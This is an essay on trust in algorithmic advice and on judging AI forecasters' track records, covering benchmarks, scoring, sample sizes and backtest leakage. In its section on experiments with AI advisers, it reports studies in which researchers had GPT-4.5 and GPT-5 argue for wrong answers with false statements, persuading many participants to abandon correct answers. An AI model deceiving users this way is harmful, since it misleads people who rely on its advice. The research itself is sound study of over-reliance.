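Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite of aversion. They asked 202 people to guess the weight of a person in a photograph, gave them the same advice, 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and the others read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses. The average weight of advice was 0.45 among people who read that it came from an algorithm and 0.30 among the others.

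The label had a similar effect on forecasts of where songs would place in the charts (0.37 against 0.21) and of how much a stranger would like a potential date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited largely through a society for the study of judgment, to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to favour the human advice.

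The two sets of findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. The people who guessed weights and song rankings never saw the algorithm make a mistake. As Logg and colleagues point out, the control groups in the 2015 studies hadn't seen one either, and they too chose the model more often than the human. People seem to favor a machine at first and turn against it once they see it make a mistake.

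The studies also differed in what the machine was compared with. In most of the 2015 studies, the alternative was the participant's own judgment. People discount almost anybody's advice in favour of their own opinion, so someone who rejects a machine's forecast may be overrating their own judgment rather than distrusting machines. Logg and colleagues tested this with the airline task and found a weaker preference for the algorithm when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of another person's. Overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation, because watching the model err also put people off it when the alternative was a stranger's judgment. Having to choose between advisers made less difference, as 75% of people given that choice preferred the algorithm to another participant.

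National security professionals who make forecasts regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. On a parole panel, a psychologist may likewise give a risk tool less weight than the lay members do, whether or not the tool is accurate.

### What hundreds of comparisons add up to

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. When people saw AI as more capable than humans at a task and didn't think the task called for attention to the individual, they preferred AI by an average of about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.27). In all other situations, they preferred humans by an average of half a standard deviation (d = −0.50). The standard deviation measures the typical spread of responses.

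Individual studies vary widely around these averages. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* leaves out eight extreme results and gives a range expected to include 80% of comparable studies. In the situations most favourable to AI, this range is −0.14 to 0.67, so some experiments would find aversion even in these situations.

Unlike a parole decision, a flood forecast seems to meet both conditions for appreciation, since a river has no personal circumstances for a machine to overlook. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* (2025) gives the example of skin cancer patients, who often prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI because they feel that their own case is unique. Parole differs in that the panel is judging somebody else, while the patient wants personal attention for himself, so the panel's members may care less about such attention than the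 prisoner does.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effects from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 participants and found a milder average aversion (d = −0.21). The aversion shrank over time and was close to zero in the most recent years. It was also smaller in more realistic studies, which suggests that some of the early aversion came from how researchers set up their experiments.

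The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots, whereas Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for software. Zehnle and colleagues also list public safety among the fields where people respond more negatively to AI, which suggests that a flood forecast would be received less well. Neither average reliably predicts how nine particular people will respond to a forecast of an 80% chance of a flood.

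### Why a preference does not settle the matter

All these effects compare responses to a machine with responses to a human, and don't measure how much weight the machine's advice deserved. The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds and the advice was off by one pound, so participants would have done best to adopt it. They gave the advice more weight when it was labeled as an algorithm's, but still far too little. Someone who first guessed 140 and moved the average share of the way toward the advice would have ended at about 150 under the algorithm label and about 147 under the human one.

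A person may also prefer human advisers and yet rely too much on a poor machine because it is the only adviser available. Aversion to a machine is sensible when it is worse than the human. The researchers in the 2015 studies could call avoiding the model a mistake because it outperformed the humans it was compared with every time.

Campaigns against algorithm aversion tend to overlook whether the forecasts deserve more weight. In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce this aversion. The average effect was 0.23 overall and 0.55 for changes to the setting in which people encounter the algorithm. The approaches they consider promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and presenting the task as more objective. A vendor could use both to promote a poor flood model, because neither depends on the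 quality of the forecasts.

### Can people learn what a machine's confidence is worth?

People would not need such nudges if they could learn from experience how far to trust a particular system. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people and an AI whose stated confidence was often misleading. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw coloured dots for one second, then the AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that verdict. They then said whether the AI was right, and were told the answer immediately afterwards. Because there were equal numbers of each colour, participants could do well only by working out what the AI's confidence meant.

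Participants learned quickly. Those with an overconfident AI judged it correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. With an underconfident AI, accuracy rose from 62% to 88%. Participants had the most trouble with an AI that was more often right when it reported low confidence. Accuracy in that group rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of its participants were still at or below 60% over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

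Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula in log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds that the person gives the AI of being right = b + w × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its stated confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 accepts the AI's stated confidence as accurate. At the start, the averages were about 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w, so when the AI claimed 60% confidence, people judged it about 71% likely to be right. After 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8, so people judged the AI about 32% likely to be right when it made the same claim.

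Both numbers shift after each round in proportion to the person's surprise, which is the gap between the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if not) and the probability they had given of the AI being right. With the overconfident AI, general trust (b) shifted by 0.46 of the surprise after an error and 0.29 of it after a success. A participant who thought the AI 80% likely to be right would therefore lower b by 0.46 × 0.8, or about 0.37, after an error and raise it by 0.29 × 0.2, or about 0.06, after a success, so one error would undo about six successes.

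That looks like the harshness towards machines in the 2015 studies, but here it was useful, because an overconfident AI's errors were its most informative results. With the underconfident AI, people adjusted their general trust more after successes, so they were not simply biased against machines that make mistakes.

However, the conditions were favorable for learning. Participants had 50 prompt answers to learn from and no opinion of their own to defend. The signal was also unusually clear, since a perfect learner could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time.

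### Four experiments with right and wrong advisers

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when prompt answers are missing. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. For example, they had to say whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth the same size would be smoother. Students got about half of the questions right, as they would by guessing.

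Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. Over the first four questions, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched.

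In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students did not. The fifth question in both was one about which the student had been unsure. The third experiment assigned 420 students at random to see the correct answers or not, and made the test much harder for the adviser. Its fifth question was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the adviser always had to argue for a wrong answer. These are the shares who switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question after a conversation:

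| Experiment | Adviser right on all four earlier questions | Right on two | Right on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: feedback, unsure students | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second: no feedback, unsure students | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third: feedback, confident students | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third: no feedback, confident students | 38% | not tested | 48% |

People who got feedback learned to tell a good adviser from a bad one, but the adviser's record made no detectable difference to people who got none. The gap between 48% and 38% could be due to chance, so it does not show that people preferred the bad adviser. Still, nearly half of them gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of to follow an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row.

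The 67% is less reassuring than it appears, because those participants had seen the adviser get four questions out of four right and then followed it the one time it was wrong. Their trust was understandable, but four correct answers did not guarantee a correct fifth. In the first experiment, where the adviser argued for the truth on about half of the final questions, students were right about those questions 51% of the time before the conversation and 47% after it.

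Part of the adviser's influence came from the conversation. Some students in the third experiment received only a one-line message stating the supposed correct answer. With feedback, 25% followed it if its record was good and 6% if it was bad. Without feedback, 19% and 16% did. A bare number on a screen may therefore influence a flood panel less than a system that can give arguments for its forecast.

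People without feedback did notice some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with a student in this group, it changed the student's mind 81% of the time if it was arguing for the correct answer and 48% if it was not. But students who had resisted a false argument did not then trust the adviser less on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

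Even people who reached that conclusion did not always act on it. Students in the first experiment rated the always-wrong adviser at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, although 61% had just followed it. Raees and Papangelis's warning about measuring reliance by asking people how much they trust a system applies here too.

Confidence in one's own answer gave some protection against being persuaded of a false one. Across the four experiments, participants who were 50% confident were about as easy to persuade of a false answer as a true one, while at 90% confidence the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. A lay body asks for a forecast because its members are unsure, so this gives it little protection. People who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade.

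### Was it because the adviser was a machine?

The fourth experiment compared advice from OpenAI's newer GPT-5 with advice from people. The 386 participants were American adults recruited online, some of whom played the adviser. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. Across all conversations, including those where the two sides agreed from the start, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time.

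A good record also increased reliance on the AI more than on human advisers. On the final question, 90% of people followed an AI that had been right every time, and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Unlike the label finding, this one could reflect differences in the advice itself. The photograph experiment gave everyone identical advice, so only the label could have made the difference. Here the advice differed, and participants were told only that they would talk to "an advisor", although 94% of those who got the AI recognised that it was an AI. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans', and many of the human advisers knew little about the questions. Even when arguing for the correct answer, the humans made false statements in 35% of conversations,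 compared with about 5% for the AI. The AI may have persuaded people because it argued better.

Trust in the AI was high from the start. When it disagreed with someone on the first question, before it had any record, it persuaded them 83% of the time. A good record could add little to that, so people mainly learned from feedback when to trust it less. This fits the 2015 studies, in which people who had not yet seen the model perform tended to favour it.

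The experiments have limits that matter for lay bodies. The first three used psychology students at one American university. The fourth reached a wider group but always gave feedback, so the evidence about missing feedback comes only from students. Participants decided alone and were not paid for correct answers. The questions were also puzzles with known answers, whereas forecasts concern future events. Forecasts are probably harder to learn from, because a dry weekend after an 80% flood forecast is only weak evidence against the system, while a wrong answer to a puzzle is clear evidence against the adviser.

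### Deciding before the answer arrives

Most lay bodies are closer to the students who never saw the correct answers. A jury disbands after giving its verdict, and a citizens' assembly that hears a forecast for 2050 will disband long before anyone can check it.

A parole board gets feedback only on the prisoners it releases. If a risk tool overstates the danger from some group of prisoners and the board always follows the tool, nobody in that group is released and the board never discovers the error.

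The flood panel is better off because it knows by Sunday whether the river rose. But if it meets five times a winter, it will take ten winters to see 50 outcomes, the number Li and Steyvers showed their participants in about nine minutes. By then, most of the panel's members will have been replaced.

Feedback does not always lead people to the better forecaster. Jones and colleagues gave their advisers perfect, middling or hopeless records over four questions, and the perfect and hopeless ones were easy to tell apart. A real flood system is more like the model in the 2015 studies, which was often wrong, but less often and less badly than the people who gave up on it. A panel may keep following a bad system if it sees no outcomes, or abandon a good one if it sees a few. Participants in the 2015 studies saw the model's errors one student at a time, alongside their own if they had also made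 forecasts. A panel could add up both sets of errors over past winters before deciding which forecaster to drop.

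## What does a forecaster's track record prove?

A good track record proves that the forecaster beat some simple alternative on one set of questions. Whether it proves more depends on how many questions there were, who chose them, and what information the forecaster could already see when answering. Researchers, companies and bloggers spent much of 2026 arguing over these points in a dispute over whether AI systems now forecast as well as the best humans. The records in that dispute are easy to misread, even though they are public and far more detailed than anything a vendor is likely to give a town council.

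### Where AI forecasters stand

Much of the argument concerns ForecastBench, an ongoing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute and introduced by Karger, Bastani and colleagues in *ForecastBench* (2025). Every two weeks it puts 500 yes/no questions to AI systems (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). Half are "dataset questions", which a program writes from data series such as share prices or counts of riots. The other half are "market questions", such as whether anyone will set foot on Mars by 2030, which come from public platforms where people bet on or forecast events.

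In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several language models. The institute's test gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the machine and the superforecasters were equally accurate, and researchers usually call a gap real only when the p-value is below 0.05. By the autumn, Harford put the best AI systems at 68.8 on the benchmark's index, superforecasters at 68.9 and an ordinary human forecast at 62.8.

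Metaculus runs a live forecasting contest between people and bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). When a yes/no question resolves yes, the bots' score against the professionals is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability). A deficit of 0.26 points therefore means that when the professionals gave the actual outcome a 50% chance, the bots typically gave it about 49.9%. In the second quarter of 2025, the deficit was 20.03 points, which means the bots typically gave about 41% when the professionals gave 50%.

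A high p-value alone does not show that two teams are close, since a contest of only three questions would usually produce one. The margin of error is more informative. In the spring 2026 contest, which had 99 shared questions, Metaculus put the bots 1.25 points behind the professionals, with a 95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. In the same terms, that interval is 47.6% to 51.2% against the professionals' 50%, so the two teams were close.

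The institute promised new superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026 but had apparently published no results from them by early December. In mid-October, Harford said the forecasts were still being gathered. On 19 November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and still cited the July results for ForecastBench. Until the new results appear, the Metaculus contest is better evidence because its humans and bots answered the same questions at nearly the same time.

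### Humans who forecast once, in 2024

The superforecasters' entry on ForecastBench consists of forecasts that 39 people made on a single date in July 2024. Today's AI systems answer different questions, and some questions are much easier than others, so the benchmark adjusts every score for difficulty. On market questions, it measures difficulty by the error of the market price. On dataset questions, a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together, using the forecasters whose questions overlap. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and shares no questions with the superforecasters, so Bastani and colleagues could compare the two only through the models that came in between.

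Forecasters are easier to compare when they answer the same questions. For its original round, ForecastBench (2025) lists a Brier score of 0.096 for the superforecasters' median forecast and 0.121 for the public's, on the same 498 questions. The 95% intervals overlap (0.076 to 0.116 and 0.101 to 0.141), but the p-value for the difference is below 0.001. This is possible because a hard question worsened both groups' scores, so comparing them question by question cancelled out most of the luck. A comparison between 2024 humans and 2026 machines loses most of that advantage.

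Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by professional superforecasters, has repeatedly pointed to this weakness. In April, its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* argued that the superforecasters had faced many questions under severe time pressure, with about eight people on each, when the company would normally use at least sixteen. It also complained that commentators were citing the wrong leaderboard. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary board that covers only dataset questions, but by mid-April three of them had fallen back below the superforecasters as more questions resolved. In July, the company's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing machines that improve every month with two-year-old forecasts by people who worked largely alone and hardly updated them.

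The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the institute concedes the main point. It acknowledges that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time, that the results may shift as more questions resolve, and that they are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The complaint about teamwork is a weaker defence of human superiority. The Metaculus professionals had three days for each question in the spring contest and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, yet finished only 1.25 points ahead.

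Good Judgment's own evidence would not pass the tests the company sets for others. It says that in its client work it has not found language models equal to superforecasters, but admits that the sample is small. It also reports that before the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates in September 2025, superforecasters held their forecast of a cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low nineties. If the market stood at 92%, being certain improved the Brier score by about 0.006, but would have produced the worst possible score, 1, if the Fed had not cut. A single success of this kind, chosen by the company, is very little evidence of skill.

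### How the same forecasts scored 80.3 and then 75.6

ForecastBench reports accuracy on a scale called the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 100 on the index, and one who always says 50% scores 50. The score is not the percentage of questions a forecaster gets right. Someone who says 51% before every event that happens and 49% before every event that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time but scores 51.

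On market questions, the superforecasters' index was 80.3 in April 2026 and 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, traced the fall to the way the benchmark rescales its scores. By August, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. Their Brier score on those was 0.0830 and the market price's was 0.1003, so they beat the price by 0.0173. ForecastBench takes that lead and subtracts it from the average error of the market price on *all* its market questions, including the thousands that superforecasters never saw. It then converts the result into the index:

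| 2026 | Average error of the market price, all questions | After subtracting 0.0173 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 0.0561 | 0.0388 | 80.3 |
| August | 0.0769 | 0.0596 | 75.6 |

Between April and August, questions on which the market had done badly joined the pool. The average error rose by 37%, which lowered everyone's index. Rankings on a given day are unaffected, because every forecaster's lead or deficit is converted in the same way, but indexes from different dates can't be compared. Cassi's index was 76.6 in August. Comparing that with the superforecasters' 80.3 from April would suggest that the humans were nearly four points ahead, but on August's scale Cassi led by one point.

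The average used in the formula also affects percentage comparisons. Good Judgment calculated in April that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters' (0.059 against 0.039). With August's average in the formula, the same absolute gap would make the AI's error about a third larger. A council comparing this year's score for its flood system with last year's should therefore ask whether the difference comes from the system or the winter. The simplest way to find out is to score the same baseline in both years.

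### Did anyone beat the market price?

On market questions, the benchmark gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. The superforecasters had this price in 2024, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Some AI systems have done little except repeat the market price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. Market prices are fairly accurate, so a system can earn a respectable score by copying them, without any forecasting skill of its own.

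Dominus asked which forecasters did better than the market price. Of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for running so many tests. Without a correction, an ordinary 95% interval will make a forecaster with no real advantage look better than the market 2.5% of the time, so 527 such forecasters would produce about 13 winners by luck. The correction Dominus used is designed to keep false findings to about 5% of all findings.

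Two entries came close, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus thinks these two results can fairly be read without the correction, because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, since anyone studying the benchmark would have tested them whatever their score. But the institute had singled out Cassi for its high score on market questions, and luck may have contributed to that score. Many of the same questions must also be in Dominus's test.

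The hurdle was also a little higher than the one Dominus describes, which is the price the forecasters received. The test scores subtract the error of the price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days later. Where both prices exist, the later one is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843. Someone who submitted the earlier price unchanged would have had an index of about 70.9 in August. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better than that, while the superforecasters scored 4.7 points above it and Cassi 5.7.

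A system that only matches the market can still be useful to people who have no market to consult. But nobody is betting on whether a small town's river will flood, so the panel would want to know how well the system forecasts without a market price. ForecastBench tests its own basic models on the same questions with and without the price. Their median index was 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is hardly better than answering 50% every time. These models cannot search for news, so the specialised systems may depend on the price much less, but ForecastBench has not tested those systems both ways.

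### How many forecasts are enough?

Even an honest record with a good baseline may be too short. Suppose the flood system has said 80% on 50 occasions. If its forecasts are calibrated and the occasions are independent, the share of occasions with floods has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50), or about 5.7 percentage points. Doubling that gives the usual 95% margin, about 11 points either way. The panel could see floods on 69% to 91% of those occasions without reason to doubt the 80%. It also could not tell this system from one whose 80% forecasts are followed by floods 75% of the time.

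A record with no failures does not show that the risk of a rare event is zero. Suppose a vendor reports that the system has called the care home safe 100 times and the home has never flooded afterwards. If the true chance of a flood were 3% each time, 100 cases without a flood would still happen with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The record therefore rules out only rates much above 3%. As a rule of thumb, when nothing has happened in n cases, the true rate could be as high as 3 ÷ n.

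| Number of cases | Margin on a true rate of 80% | Highest plausible rate if nothing has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 points | 14% |
| 50 | 11 points | 6% |
| 100 | 8 points | 3% |
| 400 | 4 points | 0.7% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases, so detecting a small difference between forecasters requires a large sample. With 99 questions, the Metaculus spring contest had a margin of about 3.6 points. Metaculus would have needed about 830 questions to shrink it to 1.25, the professionals' lead. Confirming the summer's lead of 0.26, which is too small to matter to a lay body, would take roughly 19,000 questions if the scores vary as much as they did in spring.

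These sums assume that the cases are separate. If one storm fills five rivers, five correct flood forecasts are closer to one success than to five. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how a forecaster could exploit this. Someone in 2023 answering many questions about American politics in 2025 might think the presidential election is a toss-up. By picking a winner and answering every question as if that candidate will win, that person has an even chance of an excellent score on the whole set, and a much better chance of topping the ranking than an honest forecaster has. A record should therefore give the number of separate events as well as the number of forecasts.

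### All the forecasts, from a named version

A vendor who has tried many systems can pick out one that did well by chance. If 100 versions each answered ten yes/no questions by tossing a coin, the chance that at least one would get nine or more right is about two in three. Metaculus avoids this problem by choosing its ten bots on one set of questions and comparing them with the professionals on another. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, so the fact that the best bots match the professionals doesn't show that AI forecasters in general do.

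Missing forecasts can also make a record look better than it should. ForecastBench requires entrants to answer 95% of the questions and counts each missing forecast as 50%. Metaculus is stricter about most things, but it rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside the permitted range, and it acknowledges that bots therefore avoid being penalized for their worst forecasts. A flood system that goes offline in the heaviest storms would benefit in the same way, unless the county included the missing forecasts in its score.

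An overall average also doesn't show which questions the forecaster was good at. On ForecastBench, the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count as much toward the overall score as their 521 dataset questions. Half of all the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, so traders already considered the outcome nearly certain. Early results come mostly from short-term questions because those resolve first. The record should therefore break results down by subject and by how far ahead the forecasts were made, and give the number of cases in each group. This breakdown won't show whether success in one group carries over to questions outside it.

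Finally, somebody has to identify which system made the forecasts. Metaculus let outside developers update their bots during the spring season, so one bot's score may combine results from two or three different systems, while Metaculus's own bots stayed the same. An update that improves the software also makes its earlier record less relevant. ForecastBench waits 50 days before ranking a new entry on its main board. That wait is tolerable when each round has hundreds of questions, but a town with five flood warnings a winter might never see enough forecasts from one version to judge it. The developer will then want to test the new version on past floods.

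### Tests on questions that already have answers

Testing a system on past cases is called backtesting. Outcomes can leak into such a test, and Paleka and colleagues found leaks that are surprisingly hard to prevent. Some come from the choice of questions. In 2021, it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A system given this question in a 2025 test can infer the answer without any information about her health. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have been settled by 2025 if the answer was "no". In one published dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for similar reasons.

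Search engines also leak information from after the cutoff date. A search restricted to January to September 2024 returned a page with a January date that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize awarded that October. Even when pages are correctly dated, their ranking can hint at later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to the years before the pandemic favoured pages about the city's virology institute, presumably because the ranking reflected what people have searched for since.

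A language model may also have read about the outcome in training. Developers publish a cutoff date after which a model's knowledge is supposed to end, but Paleka and colleagues treat it as a guideline. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, denied knowing of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that November. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the right date. (It may have guessed, since the press had discussed the visit in October.)

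A little leakage goes a long way. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model it as a pull on the forecast:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Let w measure how much of the answer has leaked to the system, from 0 for nothing to 1 for all of it. Suppose that without a leak the system would have given a past flood a 40% chance, for a Brier score of 0.36. With w = 0.5, the forecast moves halfway to 100%, reaching 70%, and the score falls to 0.09, so the leak has removed three quarters of the error. In general the share removed is w × (2 − w), so even w = 0.3 removes 51%. The score improves most on surprising events, where the forecast without a leak would have been furthest off, and good forecasts of those events would impress a buyer most.

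Auditors usually check for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, and suspect leakage if it did better before. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised the answers, and split the questions into earlier and later halves. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half. The innocent explanation is that a model knows more about the months just after its training than about later ones. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can never distinguish this effect from leakage.

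A sudden jump in a model's error at its training cutoff suggests leakage, meaning that the model had memorised earlier answers, because ordinary knowledge fades gradually. Testers can also run a second model whose training ended before any of the events and see how much its accuracy changes over the same period. Using such methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check. Backtests can therefore be useful, provided the tester explains how they ruled out leakage.

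The precautions are simpler for a conventional river model. The developer can fit it to the winters up to 2019 and test it on later ones, using the gauge readings and weather forecasts as they stood at the time. Readings that engineers corrected after a flood would give the model information that nobody had during the flood.

### A record on one page

The page below is for an imaginary county flood system that always gives one of four probabilities. All the figures are invented. The county, not the vendor, keeps the record.

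**River flood forecasts, October 2023 to March 2026**

| | |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the river overflow its banks by the stated time? |
| Forecasts counted | All 200. Rivers ran high on 100 occasions, and the system made a forecast two days ahead and another one day ahead each time. |
| Floods | 19 of the 100 occasions |
| Proof of timing | The county stored every forecast before the outcome. The page includes no tests on past floods. |
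| Average error (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.115 |
| Error from always saying 20%, the rate in the archive | 0.154 |
| One day ahead | 0.090, against 0.154 for always saying 20% |
| Two days ahead | 0.140, against 0.154 |
| In the town (25 occasions, 5 floods) | 0.145, against 0.160 |
| Elsewhere (75 occasions, 14 floods) | 0.105, against 0.152 |
| Version | 4.0 made the first 140 forecasts (error 0.118) and 4.1 the last 60 (error 0.108). |
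| Worst misses | Floods followed seven forecasts of 5%. The county lists the dates and places overleaf. |

| The system said | Number of forecasts | Followed by a flood | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 120 | 7 | 6% |
| 20% | 40 | 9 | 23% |
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% |

(Each flood appears twice in the second table, because the system made two forecasts for it.)

The flood panel could read this page in a few minutes and learn that the system removes about a quarter of the error that comes from quoting the archive, but less than a tenth in the town itself. Five floods are too few to show whether the town is really harder to forecast or the system was unlucky there. Most of the system's advantage comes on the last day, so a Thursday forecast for Saturday deserves less weight than a Friday one. Floods followed 14 of the 20 forecasts of 80%, too few cases to distinguish a true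 rate of 80% from one of 60%. The panel can act on this record if it should act at any probability above 10%, but the record is too short to settle whether it should act if its threshold is 75%.

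## When does a good record not carry over to the question at hand?

The county's one-page record covers only forecasts of whether the river will overflow its banks in the next day or two. Suppose the town council is impressed by it and asks the company behind the system what would happen if the town built a levee. The record contains no forecasts of that kind, and more winters of flood forecasts would not add any.

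### What if we build the levee?

A conditional forecast gives the chance of an outcome if another event happens, while a causal forecast gives the difference the event itself would make. The two are easy to confuse because the council's question could be a request for either.

Imagine 200 riverside towns, half on dangerous rivers and half on calm ones. Most towns on dangerous rivers have levees and most towns on calm rivers do not. Over ten years, they flood as follows:

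| | Towns with a levee | Of these, flooded | Towns without | Of these, flooded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous river | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Calm river | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All towns | 100 | 25 (25%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

Levees reduce the risk of flooding on both kinds of river, even though the overall chance of a flood is higher for towns with a levee (25%) than for towns without one (18%). If the towns in each row are otherwise alike, about 17.5% of all 200 would flood if every town had a levee, and 30% if none did. Statisticians call the danger of the river a confounder, because it affects both whether a town builds a levee and whether it floods.

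The 25% forecast is perfectly calibrated, since a quarter of the towns with levees do flood. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record on conditional questions and still mislead a council that assumed the gap between 25% and 18% was the effect of a levee. In Alexander's political example, a bad economy may help the opposition win an election and then continue afterwards, so a forecast of hard times "if the opposition wins" does not show that the opposition would cause them.

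The remedy in the table is to compare towns on the same kind of river. Researchers who spoke to Alexander think AI systems could do this with many confounders at once. Ten yes/no background facts make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for a machine. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method cannot adjust for a confounder nobody has listed, and adjusting for the wrong thing also misleads. If a levee encourages people to build houses behind it, a forecast that holds the number of houses fixed will leave out part of the levee's harm.

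Some vendors separate the two kinds of question. *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide from FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, directs customers to a separate causal function when they control the condition, such as which supplier to choose. That is good advice, but a council would still need evidence that the causal function is accurate.

Even the flood panel's decision on Thursday night requires a causal forecast, because its threshold for acting depends on how much damage the barriers would prevent. The county has scored 200 flood forecasts, but it hasn't scored any estimates of the damage barriers would prevent.

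### Testing conditional and causal forecasts

AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them, about a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026. The systems seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. The experts Alexander interviewed thought that AI systems still trailed the best superforecasters on these questions, and would not guess whether the systems beat an average smart person. They expected gradual improvement, and the institute is working on a new benchmark that should give a better measure within months. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) calls conditional questions especially valuable for decisions, but leaves them as a promising extension of its automatic question-writing system.

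Causal forecasts are harder to score, because a council that builds a levee never sees the same ten years without one. The institute therefore uses *Freeciv*, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which researchers can save a game, change one thing, and replay it from that point many times. Suppose a city falls in 60 of 100 replays without walls and in 35 of 100 with them. The walls lower the risk by about 25 percentage points, and researchers can compare an AI system's causal forecast with that figure. They can also ask the system ordinary and conditional questions about the same games, and measure how much accuracy it loses as the questions go from ordinary to conditional to causal.

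Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but sees no obvious reason why the losses should differ from one kind of question to the next. They might differ because an AI system can read every cause in a game's rules, while the worst error in a levee forecast may come from a cause that nobody thought of. A system's failure at *Freeciv* would be a strong reason to distrust its advice on levees, stronger than success would be as a reason to trust it.

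### Rare and distant events

Towns build levees against rare floods. If a flood of a certain size has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 74% chance that 30 years of records will not contain one. A forecasting system may therefore have a long and excellent record on ordinary high water without having been tested on the kind of flood that worries the council.

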